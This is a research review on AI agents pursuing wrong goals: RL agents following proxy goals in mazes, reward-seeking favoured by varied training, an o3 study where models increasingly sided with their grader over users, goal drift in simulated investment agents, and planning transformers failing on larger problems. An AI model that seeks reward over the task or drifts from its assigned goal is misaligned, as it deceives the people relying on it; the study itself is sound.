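| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
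|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys as well as chests | about 10% |

In keys and chests, the ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most 3 chests in either.

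Below these shares, agents scored poorly on distinguishing levels but well on ordinary ones. They scored highly on the distinguishing levels when the researchers measured progress towards the proxy goal instead. We would expect this from agents pursuing the wrong goal, and it is evidence against a loss of ability.

The 10% figure is striking because 1% already gave the agent many examples. With the paper's settings, a run in the first environment covered roughly 1.6 million levels. At 1%, the cheese was placed at random in about 15,000 of them, and the agent still learned to go to the corner.

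The thresholds depend partly on the agent's input and the length of training. In cheese on a dish, the researchers repeated the dish's position six times in the input and gave the cheese's position once, to make the proxy easier to learn. When the input gave each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not achieve what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million.

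The regret-based methods belong to *unsupervised environment design*, in which a program chooses or creates training levels for an agent as it learns. The first, robust prioritized level replay, estimates the agent's regret on newly drawn levels and saves the levels with the highest estimates to train on. The second, ACCEL, also creates new levels by randomly changing the saved ones, such as by adding a wall, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

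Both methods need to know the highest achievable reward on each level. The researchers compared two ways of getting it: taking the highest reward the agent had ever earned on that level, and calculating the true maximum.

In most cases, the regret-based methods increased the share of distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization where domain randomization did not. In cheese in the corner, every version worked with 1% distinguishing levels. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three environments, even with 0.001%. But when the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some trained agents did badly at certain positions.

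The exception was keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization if it estimated regret from the highest reward seen so far. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom earns a high reward there by luck. On the level with 10 keys and 3 chests from the first table, the alternating agent earns about 2.89 points and the hoarder about 1.78, so the hoarder's regret is at least 1.1. But if the agent has always hoarded on this level, the highest reward it has seen is 1.78 and its estimated regret is zero, which gives the adversary no reason to keep the level. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom to change levels was a disadvantage here because it let the biased estimates distort the choice of levels more.

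Calculating the true maximum solves this problem but takes much more computation as objects are added. For 3 keys and 10 chests, the researchers' program checked all 21,600 relevant orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Their formula gives about 2.7 trillion orders for 6 keys and 20 chests. A better algorithm might need to check far fewer, but the exact regret that worked so well in these small mazes will often be impractical to calculate in large ones.

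### When only large instances tell the goals apart

None of these tests varied maze size, but the theorems can apply to size if it is treated as one of the ways levels differ. What they imply then depends largely on which sizes the training method can reach.

If only, say, 0.5% of training instances are large enough to distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal, ordinary training may well produce an agent that pursues the proxy, as it did in the mazes when a similar share of instances distinguished the two. Regret-based training has an advantage because it can find those instances and use them more often.

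If no large instance is available and no small one distinguishes the goals, the advantage disappears. The share α is zero, so the first theorem applies even to perfect training. The second theorem still holds, but only for the small instances that the adversary can choose. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly has zero regret on all of them, so minimax regret training may return it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes it is possible to train on distinguishing levels once someone or something has found them, though the designer doesn't have to know those levels or the proxy goal in advance.

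The houses with one key per room show how a designer might avoid this problem without training on larger houses. If every training house has at most four rooms and as many chests as rooms, hoarding keys wastes no steps. A four-room house with one chest is no larger, but three of its keys are useless, so hoarding them wastes steps. The designer only needs to be able to vary the number of chests separately from the number of rooms.

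One ACCEL experiment supports this approach. The original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, but the program could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. This was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in mazes of the same size, even when the program used the highest reward seen so far.

Some proxy goals cannot be distinguished from the true goal on small problems. For example, "open every chest, up to a maximum of ten" matches the true goal in every house with ten chests or fewer, whatever else the designer varies. As with rules for strings, the designer must then either train on larger examples or rely on the learner's bias toward the simpler goal.

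### What varied training might favour

These experiments support varied training, but variety may also make a different kind of wrong goal more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A *reward seeker* tries to satisfy whatever determines its reward, such as a grading program, rather than do the task for its own sake.

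Suppose an agent trains on a thousand different games. Training can strengthen "work out what earns reward here, and do that" in every game, but it strengthens "collect keys" only in games where keys are useful. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the environments are diverse enough. The diversity needed follows roughly a power law in how rare the reasoning was at the start.

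Minimax regret training would not remove the goal of seeking reward. As long as the reward signal is accurate, an agent that seeks reward competently has no regret on any level and does what its designers want. Its behavior differs from what they want where the reward signal does not match the task, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the signal stays reliable on the levels that matter.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This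 suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result. Neither experiment varied only the diversity of training, so the prediction about variety still needs a direct test on models of this kind.

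## Do transformers trained to plan learn rules that survive longer problems?

A transformer trained to plan usually reads a problem as text and writes a plan one *token* (a unit such as a word or an object's name) at a time. Larger problems are harder for it than for a graph neural network because the text includes details irrelevant to the problem.

### Names, order and positions

In 2024, Rossetti and colleagues introduced PlanGPT, a transformer based on the language model GPT-2. It takes the atoms of the starting state and the goal as input and outputs a plan. They trained it on 63,000 problems per domain and reported that it solved 99.5% of test problems in Blocksworld and 94% in the grid domain Visitall.

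In *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) explain why such results may not carry over to larger problems. Object names are arbitrary, so there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign eight names to eight objects, and the model has to learn that they all describe the same problem. A graph network doesn't take the names as input. The order of the atoms is also arbitrary, and the five atoms that describe a tower of three blocks next to an empty gripper can be listed in 120 orders. PlanGPT sorts the atoms first, but an atom's position can still change when the problem has more objects.

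PlanGPT also learns a separate vector for each position in the text. If no training text is longer than 300 tokens, the vectors for positions after 300 are never trained. Larger problems usually have longer descriptions and plans, so they use these untrained vectors.

In Visitall, PlanGPT's location names contain coordinates, as in loc-x1-y2. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* reports in an appendix that replacing these with random names cut coverage from 93.8% to zero, although the input still listed which locations were connected. The same test in Blocksworld, where names carry no meaning, lowered coverage only from 99.55% to 99.36%.

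This is good evidence that the model learned a wrong rule, reading the grid from the locations' names instead of their connections, which works only when the two agree. This rule would also fail on a larger grid, where the new locations have names the model has never seen. The researchers tried only one random renaming per domain. They could have confirmed the rule by checking whether the failed plans would have worked on the grid that the new names described.

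The original Visitall score is doubtful for another reason. Of the 6,231 test problems, 1,931 were also in the training set.

### Training a transformer to ignore names

Fritzsche and colleagues changed both the network and its training. Their network reads each atom as a single unit and gets no information about positions, so the order of the atoms can't affect the result. The part that writes the plan has no position vectors either. During training, the network receives two copies of each problem with different object names and is penalized if it processes the copies differently.

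They trained this network and PlanGPT on the same small problems, with random names for all objects, and tested both on larger ones. The table shows coverage averaged over three training runs, all with a filter that blocked illegal actions. For PlanGPT, it shows results from the better of the two ways of generating plans.

| Domain | Training size | Test size | PlanGPT | New network, whole plan at once | New network, one action at a time |
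|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4, 6 or 7 blocks | 9–17 blocks | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Gripper | 2–8 balls | 12–42 balls | 0% | 15% | 79% |
| Visitall | 1–16 cells | 24–121 cells | 2% | 15% | 64% |
| Logistics | 1, 3 or 5 goals | 7–15 goals | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PlanGPT solved 44 to 67% of problems of new sizes within the training range, but none with eight blocks, one more than the largest training problems had. The new network did much better on larger problems in three domains, but Fritzsche and colleagues acknowledge that it can't consistently solve problems much larger than those in training.

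In the last column, the network chooses one action, receives the resulting state as a new problem, and chooses again. This greatly raised coverage in Gripper and Visitall. In those domains, the network could often choose a good next action but seems to have lost track of the state when it wrote a long plan, a capability failure that worsens as plans get longer.

The pattern was reversed in Blocksworld, where the network solved all the eight-block problems when it wrote whole plans and none when it chose one action at a time. In the second case, it had no record of its last move and may have kept undoing it. But Fritzsche and colleagues didn't classify the errors, and the coverage figures alone aren't enough to identify one cause across all the domains.

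### Predicting the next state

In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next state on the way to the goal instead of the next action. They used the same four domains and the same division into small and large problems. Their models were a recurrent network with one to two million parameters and a collection of decision trees, not transformers.

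The method first turns each state into a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on how many objects there are. It represents the state as a graph with a node for every object and every atom, and labels each node by type. It then updates the labels twice, each time adding information about the neighbouring nodes, and counts how often each label occurs. If we ignore the goal, the atoms in the middle of a tall tower all get the same label, so a taller tower only raises a count.

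Write φ(s) for the encoding of state s, and φ(g) for that of the goal. The model f predicts the change that the next step should make, which gives a target:

v = φ(s) + f(φ(s), φ(g)).

The planner then uses the domain's true rules to list every state it can reach in one action, and moves to the one whose encoding is closest to v.

Another encoding, included for comparison, gives each object a fixed place in the list. The table shows the best coverage on the larger problems.

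| Domain | Fritzsche and colleagues' network | Next state, fixed places | Next state, label counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 0% | 50% |
| Gripper | 79% | 0% | 42% |
| Visitall | 64% | 16% | 100% |
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Gripper figure for label counts is uncertain because the paper gives it as 42% in some places and 25% in another. The decision trees did best in Blocksworld and Visitall but solved none of the larger Gripper problems, where only the recurrent network had any success.

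These models also needed less data. In Blocksworld, they learned from plans for nine problems, while Fritzsche and colleagues used every state that could occur in those problems.

Gupta and colleagues attribute their results to learning how the world changes. The encoding may explain more of the results, because models that predicted the next state from fixed places failed almost completely. Separating the two explanations would require training a model to predict actions from the label counts, which the study didn't do.

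Small errors in the predicted states can't build up because the planner moves to a real state after every step, so the failures must come from poor choices among legal moves. The paper doesn't report whether these choices follow a pattern. In Logistics, part of the reason may be that label counts can't express more than an ordinary graph network can.

### New maps and longer paths

In most of these experiments, larger problems involved new objects and required longer plans. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separated these two changes by training small transformers to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked.

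The researchers first trained an eight-layer transformer on ten million random walks over all the maps, including those reserved for testing. This taught it which places are next to each other. After this stage it always produced legal moves but never a shortest path. They then trained it on shortest paths of up to 20 steps on one map with 2,000 places. The model was given a start and an end and had to write the directions, such as east or south, without any reasoning in between. An answer counted as correct only if it was a shortest path.

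On three new maps with different places and layouts, the model found over 90% of shortest paths when they were no longer than those in its training data. On longer paths, its success rate fell sharply, by almost the same amount on the training map as on the new maps.

One possible explanation is that a long path simply gives the model more chances to make a mistake. To test this, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two parts of at most 20 steps and gave the model each part as a separate problem.

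| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when given separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, if both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

If the model made errors at a constant rate per step, it would solve the whole path about as often as it solves both parts. That would be about 80% of the longest paths, but it solved 53%. Accumulated small errors therefore explain only part of the failure. If the last row had stayed at 81.1%, success on the longest paths would have been about 71%, so failures on the parts account for about seven of the 24 percentage points lost.

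Tong and colleagues call the remaining cause "recursive instability", meaning the model can't reliably keep applying what it has learned as the path gets longer. The term describes the failure more than it explains it. Untrained positions are an unlikely cause, because the random walks averaged about 130 tokens.

The errors don't point to a definite wrong rule either. On paths of 10 to 20 steps, 80% of the failed answers reached the goal by a route that was too long. On paths of 40 to 50 steps, 45% of the failed answers did so, 49% never reached the goal, and 6% contained an illegal move.

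On a new map, a probe of the model's internal activity predicted the remaining distance to the goal with up to 86% accuracy, choosing between ten ranges. This suggests that the model moves to whichever neighbouring place is closer to the goal. But the probe covered only distances up to 20. If the model can't represent longer distances, it should make mistakes early on a long path, while it is still far from the goal. If it loses track as its answer grows, the mistakes should come late. The published error counts don't distinguish between these cases.

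*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that transformers trained to find paths do much worse when they have to combine several known path segments to work out that one place can be reached from another.

The choice of training data strongly affected success on new maps. With one low budget, the model scored 94% when every example had a different start and end, but 82% when it saw fewer start-end pairs with 32 solutions each. Success also depended on how much of the training map the examples covered. When they included 4% of the places, pairing each place with many more destinations raised success from 8% to 29%. When they included 32% of the places, the same change raised it from 47% to 91%.

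None of this prevented the failure on longer paths, but adding a few longer training examples did. When about 1% of the training examples had 32 or 34 steps, success on 30-step paths rose to nearly 90%. Examples with 22 or 24 steps helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and examples with 80 steps made the results worse. Adding longer examples is useful in practice, but it brings 30-step paths within the training range, so the improvement doesn't show that the model can solve paths longer than those it was trained on.

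Reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a shortest path and zero for anything else, didn't solve the problem either. Training stayed stable for 20 passes through the data, whereas models trained to imitate correct paths began to overfit. But the reinforcement-trained model never did better than the best imitation-trained model, and it made the same kinds of error in similar proportions. It trained on the same problems, so it got no practice on longer paths.

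The researchers also had the model write ten answers and took either the most common or the shortest. Choosing the shortest raised success at most lengths, but success still fell as paths grew longer. These results come from small models that answer directly, so they may not apply to current general-purpose models, which can reason in writing first.

### A shortcut on star-shaped graphs

A transformer can also learn a wrong rule that fails at the size it was trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this on graphs in which several separate arms lead away from a starting point. Here is a small one:

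```
5 → 7 → 4 → 3
5 → 2 → 8 → 1
```

The model reads the six connections in random order, then the start (5) and the goal (3). It must output 5, 7, 4, 3. This path is easy to find by tracing back from the goal, because only 4 leads to 3 and only 7 leads to 4.

Language models normally train by *teacher forcing*, which means that they predict each token after seeing the correct tokens before it.

| Token to predict | Correct tokens already visible | What the model has to do |
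|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | choose between two connections by tracing back from 3 |
| 4 | 5, 7 | follow the only connection out of 7 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 4 | follow the only connection out of 4 |

A model can get the second and third answers without planning by following the only connection out of the last node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only training on the first answer can still teach it to trace the path back. That signal is weak, because a mistake at any step of the tracing makes the answer essentially random.

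Transformers and a recurrent design called Mamba learned 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path only about one time in d, where d is the number of arms leading from the start. Guessing the first step would give the same rate. Given a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

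The errors therefore show that the model follows a definite wrong rule. It makes its mistake at the first step and executes the rest perfectly. This differs from accumulating errors, where even a 1% chance of a mistake per token would spoil 87% of 200-token answers.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found another shortcut tied to size. If every arm has the same length in training, the goal always comes at the same position in the answer, and the model learns to write it there. On a longer arm, a model following this rule would write the goal too early.

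### Replies and fixes

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learned the task easily if they wrote the path backwards. Hiding the earlier correct tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training would cause similar trouble in more complex tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on its backstory.

Frydenlund (2025) disagrees in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, because small changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One change is to ask for paths to randomly chosen nodes along an arm as well as to its end. In the example above, finding 7 takes one step back, finding 4 takes two and finding 3 takes three, so the model can learn parts of the harder question from the easier ones. Mixing arms of different lengths in training helps for the same reason,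 even if the test uses only one length. Both changes leave the shortcut available, so the task can be learned without removing it.

But all of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, in tests with at most five arms of 15 nodes. When the model only had to match the first node of each arm with its last, which involves no choice between arms, it learned the whole task in just four of 80 runs, so choosing between arms may not be the main difficulty.

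Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict several future tokens at once. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, this training leads the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before it, so the model traces the path backward from the goal.

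Huang and colleagues also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every node and the shortcut no longer works. Ordinary next-token training then began to succeed, though predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. Tong and colleagues' results support the view that the shortcut is a narrow problem. Their models also learned from next tokens, but a grid usually offers several possible moves, so the models couldn't just follow the only one available.

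Predicting several tokens doesn't always help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while training a model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear gave perfect accuracy. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model trained to predict its own next internal state solved nearly every graph of every shape tested. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) placed future subgoals in the training text, which let a model solve graphs with two arms of length ten using subgoals it generated itself. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that models that fill in an answer in any order did well, but their training was unstable.

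Even a model that has learned to trace the path back may fail on longer arms, because it has to trace the whole arm before it writes its first token and has a fixed number of layers. In theory, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the arm's length, but Frydenlund considers it unclear whether the method that achieves this is harder to learn than tracing one node per layer. A model that writes the path backwards avoids this limit because it needs only one look-up for each token.

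## Do current language models keep to goals and rules on longer tasks?

Researchers know the size of every problem a purpose-built planning transformer was trained on, but they usually don't know this for general-purpose language models, because developers publish few details of the training data. A test can show that a language model does worse on larger problems, but researchers can only infer whether those problems are larger than the ones in training.

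### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with the help of a third peg. A larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player must move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. The smallest number of moves M(n) therefore satisfies

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

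which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the plan, while the procedure stays the same.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides on a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer and had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. A simulator checked every move, and a solution didn't have to be the shortest.

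In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Around the size where accuracy collapsed, they also wrote less reasoning than on slightly smaller puzzles, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

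Lawsen (2025) soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. One of its objections concerns the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens, but the list for 13 doesn't. The last two columns of the table show the chance of a perfect answer if a model makes mistakes independently at a constant rate.

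| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | No mistake, at 1% per move | No mistake, at 0.1% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically zero | 0.03% |

Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they ran out of tokens, but suggests that they were cutting their answers short, since some outputs contained statements about stopping to avoid excessive length. Lawsen also objects that the original study scored models as failing on River Crossing problems that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although the number of trials was small.

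In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, but their main finding held. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and the models failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. A token limit can't explain mistakes that early. They also rejected asking models to write a program as a test of reasoning, because solutions to these well-known puzzles are probably in the training data.

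The two sides were partly measuring different things. A model that writes a correct program can state a rule that works at every size, even if it is recalling the rule from training. A wrong list of moves shows that the model can't reliably carry out the rule hundreds of times in one answer. This capability failure gives no reason to think that the model has learned a wrong rule for larger towers.

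*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that models fail on longer tasks because small random errors accumulate. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disks numbered in random order to rule out memorized answers. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, as the paper's formula for such errors predicts. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, whereas a constant rate would put it at about the same point in both.

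*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that broke the 20-disk puzzle into small steps and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The collapse at seven or eight disks was therefore a limit of particular models writing one long answer, and this system passed it within months. *LEAD* (2026) also has models work through the puzzle one step at a time. It asks for the resulting state as well as the move at each step, to distinguish badly chosen moves from mistakes in updating the pegs.

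### Planning benchmarks

Planning competitions give a broader test, because their problems vary in more than length. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, while those in PlanBench, a common test for language models, have at most five. Each model received the formal description of the domain and the problem, had one attempt and could not use tools. A separate program checked the plans.

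The researchers also made a second version of every problem, replacing all the names, including those of actions and predicates, with random strings. This doesn't affect traditional planners, which don't use the meaning of names.

| Solver | Solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
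| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (traditional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (traditional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best traditional planner, which had 30 minutes and one processor core per problem. Developers have since released stronger models, which may solve more.

The small transformer PlanGPT had solved no problems in one domain when locations were given random names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with random names. Memory may partly explain this, because Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone. In the four domains it never recognized, it still solved 134 problems, down from 141.

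GPT-5 found a plan with 1,729 steps for a problem in the lift domain Miconic. In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often followed much the same strategy as the policy D2L learned from five-block problems, except that Gemini put every block on the table before building the target towers.

The models' results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems but only 16 in Rovers and 15 in Sokoban. LAMA solved 34 in Rovers. Corrêa and colleagues group the results by domain, not by problem size, so it isn't clear how quickly success falls as problems grow. Some failures may again be due to length, since Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

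Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, are more sceptical of using language models as planners. A model that writes plans directly can produce invalid ones and can miss a plan that exists. Checking the plans catches the invalid ones but doesn't find a plan the model missed. They describe a shift towards having the model write a program that solves a whole family of problems and then runs without the model.

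Such a program can still contain a wrong rule. In *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues tested Python planners written by a language model on problems of sizes 10 to 100. The programs scaled well in Blocksworld and in the delivery domain Transport, but the Satellite program struggled above size 50. It also solved only 40 to 80% of problems that started with an instrument already on, although these were easier for a graph network and for LAMA than the standard problems. The standard problems always start with every instrument off, so they could not reveal this mistake, which was unrelated to size.

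### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that solves a long task only sometimes may be making different mistakes each time or repeating the same one. To measure this as bias and variance, Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They compared the average result with the right one (bias) and the individual results with that average (variance):

error = bias² + variance.

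They call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. For programming tasks, a passed test counts as one and a failed test as zero. If a model passes a test in a share q of its attempts, then

error = 1 − q, bias² = (1 − q)², variance = q(1 − q).

Suppose a task has two tests, and compare three models:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes test 1, always fails test 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
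| Passes each test in half its attempts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test in a tenth of its attempts | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

The first two models have the same error rate, but only the first makes the same mistake every time. The third shows a weakness of the measure. A model that acts at random and almost never succeeds counts as mostly biased because its results are nearly always the same, even if its actions vary. By this standard, the Tower of Hanoi collapse would be almost entirely bias, even if every attempt went wrong at a different move.

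Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error on longer tasks. This might be because longer tasks are usually harder, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but much less consistent.

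This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer when it is already uncertain. In fact, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced variance's share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging E answers reduced it more reliably, cutting variance to about 1/E of its original size while leaving bias unchanged. But averaging can't reverse an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

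Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The result was clearer in a toy experiment, where Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer from this that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

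These are the best reasons to think that long tasks mainly produce incoherence. But Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective in their tasks matched the intended one fairly well. They expect that where the two objectives differ, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve. The objectives differ in the keys-and-chests game, because its training levels rewarded hoarding keys as much as opening chests. The study therefore gives little evidence of how often a long task would expose a wrong goal of this kind.

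### Goal drift in agents

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's assigned goal was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. As it traded, it received news and emails that favoured the other goal without ordering it to switch. For example, an agent told to minimize emissions might read that pension funds were suffering from low returns.

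For each run, the researchers calculated the share φ of the available money that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal. They compared it with a run without pressure:

drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure),

or zero if the difference was negative. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

When given a brief statement of the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other greatly reduced drift.

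A harder test used those firmer instructions but had the agent temporarily pursue profits to raise money before returning to cutting emissions. All the models drifted more when this phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 periods and more than 90,000 tokens, and was only slightly slow to sell old ones. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks that no longer fit their goal than at buying the right new ones.

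Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, most agents drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive. The drift score doesn't distinguish an agent with a wrong goal from one that has stopped functioning, because an agent that copies random text can't trade at all and still gets the highest possible score.

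*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 periods of pressure, but GPT-4o mini, tested again, still drifted.

The newer models did less well when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to recognize the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. In another test, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 periods. Only GPT-5.1 returned fully to the main goal within ten periods, and most models scored worse than when the temporary phase lasted 16 periods.

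In the 32-period test, the agents put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had bought. They may have been following a wrong rule, such as "invest new money correctly and leave the rest alone", since they were neither acting aimlessly nor consistently pursuing the old goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered money already invested. In an earlier comparison, GPT-5-mini drifted noticeably more when the instructions left out that explicit requirement, so some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions.

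Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini in this task recovered fully, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments.

Agents that work in teams can drift because of their roles. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the main goal. Its example is an agent that checks other agents' work and rejects results that are already good enough.

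### Rules that fade in long conversations

On a long task, an agent can also keep its goal but stop following the limits on how to pursue it. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that performance drops steeply as tasks get longer and have more constraints that apply to the whole task. In TRIP-Bench, one of the benchmarks it covers, agents plan trips within a fixed budget and schedule over more than 150 tool calls, and breaking a single constraint can ruin the whole plan.

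*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) examined which rules models stop following. Twelve models received eight formatting rules and then worked on a simulated server problem. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, each model had to write a detailed report. In the main condition, descriptions of 20 extra tools added about 10,000 tokens to the conversation.

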